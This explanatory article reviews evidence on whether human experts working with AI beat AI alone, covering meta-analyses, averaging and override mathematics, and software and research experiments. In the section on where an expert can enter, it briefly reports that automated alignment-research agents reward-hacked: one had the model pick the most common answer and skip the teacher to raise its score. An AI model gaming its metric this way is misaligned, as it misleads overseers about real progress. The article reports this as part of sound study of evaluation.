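# Does a human expert plus AI outperform the AI alone? Evidence from software and research work

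## What is being compared

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work on the same task, and the person can change the course of the work or its result. Many experts in software and research now work this way, giving an AI system a problem, watching what it produces and correcting it. They could instead leave the system to finish the problem alone. Experiments can test whether the expert's involvement improves the outcome, and by enough to justify the expert's time.

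People call a human expert working with an AI a "centaur", after the creature that is half human and half horse. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, calls it conventional wisdom that centaurs always do better than either partner alone, and gives the popular short form: "AI won't take your job. A human using AI will take your job." In early 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that software engineering was in a "centaur phase" that might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*.

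Kahn reports an advertising experiment in which business researchers compared ads made by human experts, experts' ads that an AI then edited, and ads made entirely by AI. The all-AI ads did best, raising click-through rates by 19%, while the edited ads did worse than the experts' unaided work. Across more than 100 experiments, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Thomas Malone of MIT, who helped pool those results, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that "many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better". A reanalysis led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development suggests that the pooled finding was too pessimistic.

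### Three arms and two kinds of gain

Settling the question requires an experiment with three arms, or conditions. In the first, the human works alone. In the second, the AI works alone, which means that a person sets the task and the measure of success but nobody intervenes after the start. In the third, called the hybrid, the human and AI work together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of gain from a human-AI combination. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the human alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

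MIT Sloan gives an example of augmentation without synergy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, an AI system alone 73%, and people working with the system 69%. Working with the AI made people 14 points more accurate, which is augmentation. But the combination was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so there was no synergy, and the AI alone was the better choice if only accuracy mattered. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%, which is synergy.

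Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the definition into symbols. Let X be the truth about a case, H the human's answer, A the AI's answer and F the final answer after the two are combined. Synergy requires two inequalities to hold together:

- Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), which is human augmentation
- Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X), which they call AI augmentation

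Improving on the AI alone is a lower bar than synergy, which requires the expert and AI together to beat both the expert alone and the AI alone. If the AI is the stronger partner, a team that beats it also has synergy. If the human is stronger, beating the AI may not mean much. A bird expert who scores 81% while ignoring an AI that scores 73% still beats the AI alone by 8 points. Studies therefore need to measure the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together, even for readers who care about only one of the comparisons.

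### The missing arm

Many well-known productivity studies compare people working with AI to people working without it, and have no AI-alone arm. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools. METR began a larger experiment with the same two conditions in August 2025. METR (2026) judged that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its own data very weak evidence of how much more. The human-alone arm is also becoming hard to fill, as between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

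Most studies of people working with AI don't measure how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. For only 171 of those effects, fewer than one in ten, was the AI also measured by itself.

An experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) illustrates the problem with leaving out an AI-alone condition. Human evaluators tried to reproduce the computed results of research papers, in 25 runs by hand and 25 with an AI system. Five of the manual runs hit the three-hour time limit and none of the assisted runs did, which is a substantial gain over humans alone. But the evaluators reported that the AI completed 19 of its 25 runs without help, apart from two setup steps that the protocol assigned to the human. For those 19 runs, the gain is evidence about the AI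 and provides almost none about the value of having a person work with it.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for scoring the human and the AI together as a team, whereas most benchmarks test the AI alone. That would produce more hybrid arms, but measuring what each member contributed also requires a separate score for each.

### Agents, and tasks that a program can score

Until recently, it made little sense to test AI alone on long tasks, because a chatbot gives one reply and waits for the next message. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent splits a goal into subtasks, searches for information, chooses tools, writes and runs software, inspects the intermediate output, and changes its plan when it finds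 an error. Such a system can run for hours, and the expert has to decide whether to step in at all.

Researchers also need a way to score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a task "outcome-gradable" if a program can measure success without expert judgement. Their agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked on one such task, which was to find ways to train a strong AI model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. The score is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from the true answers. A training method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 missing points and scores 0.75, while a method that only matches the teacher scores 0.

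Most research is harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy". On crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it. An example of a fuzzy task is inferring from imperfect tests whether an AI model will behave well once people are using it. Three-arm experiments are much easier to run on crisp tasks, because scoring takes little effort and nobody disputes the score. Experts may have more to offer on fuzzy tasks, so a win for the AI alone on a crisp task does not show who would win on a fuzzy one.

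### The person inside "AI alone"

People chose the problem in every one of these experiments. Anthropic writes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same weak-to-strong project, that it "deliberately chose" a problem unusually well suited to automation because success has a single objective measure. Wen and colleagues also selected the two models and the datasets, tuned earlier methods as a baseline, and removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment. All of this work took expertise and came before the agents started.

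"AI alone" corresponds to the fourth level of the autonomy scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of an open AI model. At that level, an AI plans, executes and iterates by itself within objectives that humans have defined. At the fifth and highest level, the AI also identifies the research objectives. The model's developers placed running experiments at the fourth level in their own work, but put the design of the model's architecture at the second and never above the third.

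### Where an expert can enter

Steering is any human input that changes what the AI does after someone has set the task. It can come at several points:

- The expert chooses a direction. Anthropic's researchers gave each of nine agents a different and intentionally vague starting place. One was to try tools for looking inside the model, another to think about reweighting the training data.
- The expert prescribes a procedure. In other runs the same researchers required a fixed sequence, in which the agents had to propose ideas, then make a plan, then write the code, and so on.
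- The expert gives a hint midway. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, agents that get stuck produce a readable report on the obstacle. A mathematician annotates the report or issues an instruction, and the agents resume from a saved checkpoint without starting over.
- The expert overrides a result, replacing the AI's answer with their own. Campagner and colleagues distinguish "corrective overriding", where the human was right and the AI wrong, from "detrimental overriding", where it was the other way round.
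- The expert reviews at the end. Kahn describes a law firm where junior lawyers used to research and write memos, and now check and edit memos that an AI has drafted.

By this definition, the runs in which Anthropic's agents received starting points were lightly steered. The project also included runs without starting points, which are the true AI-alone arm.

The entry points take very different amounts of the expert's time. Giving a starting direction may take minutes, while under the "collaborator" arrangement in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the researcher reviews each output and assigns the next task for as long as the project lasts. The order of work can matter too. Kahn cites a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion on the doctor's diagnosis,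 the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone.

People also check AI-alone results at the end, which makes that arm harder to distinguish from human plus AI. Anthropic's agents sometimes engaged in reward hacking, meaning they raised the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, and instructed the strong model to pick it and skip the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries. This enforced the measure they had set at the start, so the arm remained AI alone, whereas repairing the entries would have made it a hybrid.

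### What makes a comparison fair

The groups being compared should have equal time, and it matters whether researchers measure that time in calendar days or total hours worked. In Anthropic's project, two researchers spent seven days on the human baseline, and nine agents then worked for five days. But the agents accumulated 800 hours of work, whereas two people working twelve hours a day for a week would accumulate 168.

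Both sides should also get the same number of attempts. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researcher had outscored 28 human safety researchers at devising remedies for misbehaviour in AI models. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise a submission, while the AI could test a method and improve it, so Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct comparison. The choice of humans also matters. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), all 28 had at least a year of technical experience and a paper on the relevant problem, but researchers at the leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and incentive to find stronger ideas.

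The expert-plus-AI arm and the AI-alone arm should use the same model. If an expert using last year's model loses to this year's model running alone, the result shows only that models improved.

Finally, most studies leave out how much work the human does. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) estimated this effort by adding the number of tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that AI models process) a user wrote to half the number the user had to read. Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality group, the total ranged from 854 to 60,324, a roughly 70-fold difference for equally good plans. They call a success that took little effort a "productive success" and one that took a lot a "costly success". The measure is rough because token counts miss thought and attention, but the difference in effort would not show up at all in a study that reports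 only quality.

Cost is another rough measure. Anthropic's agents cost about $22 an hour, including the expense of training models. METR paid its developers $150 an hour in its first experiment and $50 in its second. At those prices, an hour of expert steering costs as much as two to seven hours of agent time, so the hybrid should have to beat an AI given those extra hours.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to these standards than most studies. In it, 45 students and recent graduates attempted programming problems, some unaided and some with a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The same agent also attempted the problems alone. Every arm had a 60-minute limit. The humans alone solved 18.89% of the problems, the AI alone 0.67% and the hybrid 31.11%. The hybrid used more computation, about 2.2 million tokens per problem against 0.5 million for the AI alone. But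 extra attempts would not have closed the gap, since the AI alone solved only 3.11% with ten tries.

This is synergy in a fairly equal comparison, but on unusual problems. Luo and colleagues accepted a problem template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of the test versions and each of the other leading models solved at most 10%. The AI's near-zero score therefore follows from how they selected the problems, and the experiment cannot show how common such problems are in ordinary programming. Luo and colleagues tested models available in July 2025 and expect better agents to eventually solve some of these tasks alone.

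## Theory: when a combination can beat its better member

An expert can improve on an AI's results only by being right in some cases where the AI is wrong. The pair must then use the expert's answer in those cases and keep the AI's answer where the AI is right. How hard this is depends partly on how they combine their work, for example by averaging numerical estimates or by having the expert replace some of the AI's answers.

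### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a human expert and an AI each estimate a quantity, such as how many days a software project will take, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let σH and σA be the standard deviations (spreads) of the human's and the AI's errors. The error correlation ρ measures how strongly their errors tend to go in the same direction on the same cases. When ρ is 0, knowing one error does not help predict the other, and when ρ is 1, the two errors rise and fall together exactly.

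If the pair gives weight w to the human's estimate and 1 − w to the AI's, the variance of the combined error (the square of its spread) is

w²σH² + (1 − w)²σA² + 2w(1 − w)ρσAσH

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this variance smallest:

w* = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are identical. The weight therefore has the same sign as the numerator, which is positive only if ρ is below σA/σH. The less accurate the human is compared with the AI, the lower the correlation must be for the human's weight to be positive.

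Suppose an expert's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, so that σA = 1 and σH = 2. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the best weight on the human is 0.2, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.8. A much worse estimator can therefore still help, but only if its weight is small. Any weight above 0.4 makes the pair worse than the AI alone, and equal weights raise the variance to 1.25. At ρ = 0.5 the best weight is zero, so the human adds nothing. Above 0.5 the best weight is negative, so the pair should move away from the expert's estimate, which few teams would think to do. This helps because the expert tends to err in the same direction as the AI, but by more.

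If a better AI halves σA to 0.5 and the expert stays the same, the expert adds nothing once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.25. Even an expert whose errors are independent of the AI's now reduces the error variance by only about 6%, compared with 20% before.

In practice, human and AI errors often correlate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared the errors of people and large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found positive correlations. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

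Byun and Wilder also studied a person who does not know how accurate the AI is, which is common when models change every few months. A person who knows exactly how the AI's errors relate to their own can gain from any new information it provides. If they know only that the AI is at least somewhat informative, they can still be sure of doing better than they would alone when the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate human, which Byun and Wilder interpret as a move towards automation.

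### Overriding the AI's answers

Much software and research work leaves nothing to average. A reviewer accepts a code change or rewrites it. Let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, f the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer fixes, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The team's accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

The reviewer helps only if the fixes outnumber the spoiled answers, which happens when a is below f/(f + s).

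Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 90% of 10,000 answers right, the reviewer fixes 600 and spoils 450, which raises accuracy to 91.5%. If the AI gets 97% right, the reviewer fixes 180 and spoils 485, which lowers accuracy to about 94%. At these rates, the reviewer improves the results only when the AI's own accuracy is below about 92.3%.

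| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy with this reviewer | Highest spoiling rate at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 6.7% |
| 92.3% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| 97% | 94.0% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 94.7% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that the reviewer keeps fixing 60% of errors, which is probably optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. Checking very accurate output can therefore become more expensive. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

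Reviewers also see the AI's answer before they judge it, and may simply adopt it. An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) included 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People who worked on parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern.

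A reviewer can avoid much of the damage by looking at fewer cases. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) propose two cut-offs on the AI's confidence score. The system accepts cases above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and sends only the rest to a person. In their simulations, additional review eventually added little benefit.

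Suppose the AI that is 97% right is unsure about a tenth of its answers, and only 80% of those are right. If the reviewer who fixes 60% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones checks only that tenth, the override formula gives an accuracy of 88% on it. The team's overall accuracy is then 97.8%, compared with 94% when the same person reviews everything, and only one case in ten has to wait for a human.

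The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested the method by using the AI's confidence to decide when human ratings should replace its own. When the human rating was a majority vote of several raters, accuracy was 3% higher than with the AI's ratings alone.

### Different information and different readings

An expert's errors can be independent of the AI's for two main reasons, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. In the first, the expert knows something that the AI does not. For example, a developer might have heard that a customer is about to abandon a feature, though nothing in the code suggests it. In the second, the expert and the AI have the same data but interpret it differently.

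How a human and a machine should work together also depends on how their strengths differ. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) distinguishes between combining both judgements on each case and dividing the cases between them. Dividing the cases makes sense if each partner is clearly better at a recognisable kind of case.

People and image-recognition networks can have difficulty with different pictures. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks classified the same photographs. For some pictures, all six people who saw them answered correctly with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks did. Other pictures were easy for the networks, but nearly all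 the people got them wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues then combined the answers with a Bayesian model, a statistical method that uses evidence to update the probability of each category. The model treats each partner's confidence as a noisy signal of the truth. It uses pictures with known answers to estimate how strong each signal is and how closely the two correlate. For a new picture, it works out the most probable category, giving less weight to evidence that both partners are likely to share.

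The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairing a person with a network therefore added more new evidence than pairing two people or two networks.

Steyvers and colleagues counted a human–machine pair as complementary only if it beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Unlike the test for synergy, this one compares pairs with other pairs, which is useful for a team that could replace its human reviewer with a second AI. Pairs passed only when the person and the machine were similarly accurate, within a fairly narrow range. That range would widen if their signals were completely uncorrelated, but a large enough gap in accuracy would still rule out complementarity.

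Within those limits, a network less accurate than a person could be a better second opinion than another person, and adding a person to a network more accurate than any human could improve on the network alone. As in the averaging case, the correlation has to be below a ratio, here the weaker partner's signal strength divided by the stronger partner's.

The pair also did better when the model used each partner's confidence. On the most distorted pictures, the pair was right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the chosen categories, and 74.8% when it also used both partners' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse.

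These results come from image networks that were current in 2022 or earlier, and a statistical model combined the human and machine judgments. They show what a pair can achieve when the evidence is weighed well, which people may not manage on their own. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same approach to language models, measuring a model's uncertainty by how improbable each possible answer is under the model.

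### The broken leg

*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas, describes the classic case for overriding a machine. A formula might give a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is easy to verify and leaves little doubt that the professor will stay home.

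An expert who overrides the AI only in such cases will fix few errors but spoil very few correct answers. Suppose the expert fixes 10% of the AI's errors and spoils one correct answer in a thousand. If the AI is 97% right, the team will be 97.2% right, and the team will beat any AI that is less than about 99% right. The more active reviewer, who catches six times as many errors, would lower accuracy from 97% to 94%.

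Experts have seldom shown this restraint. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl describes a meta-analysis of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the experts' informal judgement over a formula. Those studies mostly compared the expert with the formula, so they do not show what happens when an expert can see the formula's prediction and change it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reviewed evidence on that question and concluded that clinicians who were free to override the formula found too many exceptions, so their harmful changes outnumbered their helpful ones.

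Meehl's formulas had a fixed list of inputs, but a modern AI agent can take a broken leg into account if someone tells it. An expert who knows a decisive fact may therefore do better to tell the agent than to overrule it, because the agent can then work out what else the fact changes, and the expert does not have to redo the whole judgement.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

One natural rule is to follow whichever partner is more confident, and another is to average their probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule of this kind is safe in general. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

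- The task is to answer yes or no, and the score is the share of right answers.
- Both partners are calibrated, so that when one of them gives a 70% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" in 70% of such cases.
- A fixed rule with no random element turns the two probabilities into an answer, and uses no other information.
- Nobody has data on how the two partners' predictions relate to each other and to the truth.

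They call a rule "reliable" if it never does worse than the less accurate partner, whatever the mix of cases. This is a much lower standard than synergy, but they proved that a reliable rule must always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. Any other rule will do worse than both partners on some set of cases.

A small example in the style of their proof shows how. It has 100 cases, 70 of them "yes" and 30 "no". The human recognises 50 of the "yes" cases with certainty and gives each of the other 50 a 40% chance of "yes", which is correct on average because 20 of them are "yes". The AI recognises exactly those 20 "yes" cases with certainty and gives each of the remaining 80 a 62.5% chance, which is also correct on average because 50 of them are "yes".

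On the 30 "no" cases, the human's estimate is 40% and the AI's is 62.5%. The average is just over 51%, so the averaging rule answers "yes" and gets all 30 wrong. It scores 70% overall, the same as the AI alone, while the human alone scores 80%. If we add another 100 cases in which the human and the AI swap roles, each alone is right on 75% of the 200 cases and the combination on only 70%.

Both partners reported their uncertainty honestly, but each partner's probabilities were reliable only on average across all the cases that looked alike to that partner. They could be badly wrong for the cases where the other partner disagreed. Only complete certainty avoids this problem, because no further information can change it. This supports a division of labour in which one partner decides and the other corrects only obvious errors, as in the broken-leg example.

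The theorem proves only that confidence alone cannot guarantee success, which doesn't mean that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. One is for the partners to make independent predictions, as in the mathematics of jury voting. The other is to use past cases to learn when each partner tends to be right. An expert who has worked with an AI system for months may have learned some of this, though a new model can make part of that experience outdated.

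The result also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, averaging the human's and the AI's probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two. But the average can still do worse than the AI alone, as in the earlier example where equal weights raised the variance from 1 to 1.25.

Algorithms can also learn from past cases how to combine human and AI input effectively. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes algorithms that use input from both to build a set of plausible answers instead of choosing one. Across several kinds of data, these sets outperformed those built by the human or the AI alone.

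### When the AI repeats what the person knows

People may also misjudge how much new evidence the AI has given them. An AI can make people less accurate if they do not notice that its output repeats information they already have, according to an MIT press release (WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, November 30, 2026) on *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

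In this model, the human and the AI each hold "cues", or pieces of evidence, about a yes-or-no question. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. Someone who ignores the overlap adds all the AI's evidence to their own and counts the shared part twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. A separate quantity, trust, measures the weight the person gives the AI's evidence compared with what their beliefs would justify. A trust value of 1 means no discount, and anything lower is undertrust.

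A perfectly rational person cannot lose on average from seeing extra evidence. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), therefore splits the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for using it badly. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

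Kong and colleagues worked out where this happens. Let c be the AI's capability divided by the human's, where capability measures the total strength of the evidence each one holds. For a person who ignores the overlap completely and has a trust of 1, the results are:

- The team beats the human alone if c > 2λ − 1.
- The team beats the AI alone if c < (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / (4λ).

If a person working alone is right 75% of the time and the overlap is 50%, the team is the best option until the AI alone is right about 80% of the time. If the overlap is 90%, the team is best only when the AI alone is right between about 73% and 76% of the time. Below that range the person does best alone, and above it the AI does.

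Double-counting does little harm to accuracy in this example. At 90% overlap, the worst case is an AI that is right about 64% of the time, which lowers the person's accuracy from 75% to about 74%. The loss is larger with a strong AI, when the team is less accurate than the AI would be alone.

In the paper's model, a person who ignores the overlap can do worse than the better partner would alone, but never worse than both. The model therefore does not support WebWire's claim that, with high overlap and strong correlation neglect, the team will do worse than either partner would alone.

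Trusting the AI less limits the damage from double-counting when the AI is weak, but it wastes good evidence when the AI is strong, so the AI alone overtakes the team sooner. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and the task.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, saw a response from one of two AI models released in 2024, and could then change their answer. In the 2,199 pairs of answers they analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

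That is a large augmentation, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can achieve one just by always following a more accurate AI. Workers with GPT-4o, the stronger model, were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b were right 79.5% of the time and the model alone 78.7%, a difference too small to count as synergy.

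The main problem in this experiment was undertrust. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight a rational person would have. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, and there was little evidence to double-count, since the estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The experiment therefore hardly tests the danger that the press release emphasises, which is a result of the theory.

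When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers ended up with the model's answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, using only the workers' confidence and the model's accuracy on each question. In disagreements, it picked GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, which would have raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below the model alone. For Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the model's response and judge its reasoning.

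Experts may be at greater risk of double-counting than these crowd workers were. In the model, if an AI draws its cues at random from all the cues on a subject, the expected overlap equals the share of all those cues that the human holds. An expert holds a larger share, so the expert will have already counted more of the AI's evidence.

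## Pooled experiments on human-AI combinations

The broadest evidence on how often human-AI combinations outperform the better of the two alone is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only papers that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. This left 74 of 5,126 papers. Those papers reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions, giving 370 comparisons in total.

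### A loss on average

The experiments used different measures, including accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the combination's average score minus a baseline's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for bias. For synergy, the baseline is whichever of the human and the AI did better alone. If the better partner averages 80% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination averages 77.7%. By convention, a g of around 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

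The pooled g for synergy was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The loss was small but unlikely to be due to chance. Dropping any single experiment or paper left the estimate between −0.28 and −0.19. The combination did much better than humans alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). That gain may be overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helps people are more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

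The comparison with the AI alone gave a g of 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be zero. This average also mixes two very different groups of results:

| Baseline for the combination | All 370 comparisons | AI stronger alone (249) | Human stronger alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
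| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

(Separate statistical models produced the three rows, so figures that should match, such as −0.54 and −0.53, differ slightly.)

On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination still beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation among all the pooled results, so most of it reflects real differences between experiments.

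### Which partner was stronger

The bird and hotel-review results described earlier come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). They used the same design, interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Participants saw the AI's prediction for each case, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type.

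People were more accurate than the AI at classifying bird images. Out of every 100 images, the AI alone got 27 wrong and the combination only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. The AI was more accurate than people at detecting fake hotel reviews, and the combination did worse than the AI alone, so people introduced more errors than they corrected.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a genuine one has little basis for judging whether the AI is right. This is a hypothesis, and the two tasks differ in other ways too.

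A simpler mechanism could produce much of the same pattern. In more than 95% of the systems in the pool, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People who take some of the AI's good advice will usually do better than they would alone. Any such improvement counts as synergy if they were already better than the AI, but if the AI was better, they have to close the whole gap before they can outperform it. The table fits this account. People gained more when the AI was stronger than they were (0.74) than when it was weaker (0.40), but with the stronger AI they still did worse than the AI alone.

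A strong AI may also discourage people from correcting it. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage reduces the human corrections that synergy depends on. They also found that synergy can survive automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's wrong answers, if the human and the AI tend to err on different cases.

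All three explanations imply that a winning combination can start to lose when a new model overtakes the human. On CentaurEval's programming problems, people alone far outscored the AI and the hybrid did best, so these problems belong in the table's right-hand column. A better agent could move them to the middle column.

The pooled loss was the same (−0.23) in experiments with expert participants and in those without. The result depended on whether the participants were better than the particular AI they worked with, and experts such as doctors or programmers may not be.

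### Decisions and creation

Results also differed by type of task. Decision tasks, in which people chose from a set of options or gave a number, made up 336 of the 370 comparisons and had an average g of −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). The other 34 comparisons came from creation tasks, which called for an open-ended response such as a text, and had an average g of 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the average for creation tasks is too uncertain to establish synergy.

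Vaccaro and colleagues propose that creation tasks leave more room than decision tasks for dividing the work. Writing a document may require knowledge that only the human has and include routine passages that the AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the complete decision, and then the human chose between the two answers.

Combinations may have beaten the AI alone in creation tasks because the AI was poor at those tasks. In creation tasks the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 but humans alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the AI usually performed worse than the humans. In decision tasks it beat the AI alone by 0.22 and humans alone by 0.65, which suggests that the AI usually performed better. Because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature in a separate analysis, they could not tell whether creation tasks suit combinations or whether the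 AI systems of the time were poor at them. If poor AI was the reason, the advantage should have shrunk as models got better at writing and programming. Vaccaro is more hopeful, and told MIT Sloan that generative AI suits collaboration because people can use it to draft, edit and rework material repeatedly.

Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but with just four comparisons the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The individual cases are more informative:

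- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists review an AI's analysis of a patient and give it feedback on specific features. The AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the therapists' input and 75% for therapists alone.
- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to classify the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person, and to pass on the rest. The combination scored 84%, the AI alone 75% and people alone 67%.
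- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit summaries that an AI had written. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8).

The therapists and the image classifiers both achieved synergy with an AI that was stronger than they were, although combinations with a stronger AI usually did worse than the AI alone. Neither experiment had a person review every answer and decide whether to overrule it. Of the participants in the pooled experiments, the therapists came closest to an expert steering an agent, because they supplied information and let the AI work out the result.

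### What the pool leaves out

Most of these experiments look little like present-day software or research work. In 312 of the 370 comparisons, the task was to sort something into categories. All 370 came from laboratory or online settings rather than people's ordinary jobs. In 65 comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI's output, a method known as "Wizard of Oz", instead of using a working system.

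The average loss also came mainly from older experiments and simpler models. The pooled g was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, then 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. The average was −0.02 for deep-learning systems, which use large neural networks, and −0.59 for simpler models. Vaccaro and colleagues saw possible signs of progress in the yearly figures, but noted that any progress was slow compared with AI's own. Their search for studies ended in June 2023, before AI agents could work on a software project unattended for hours.

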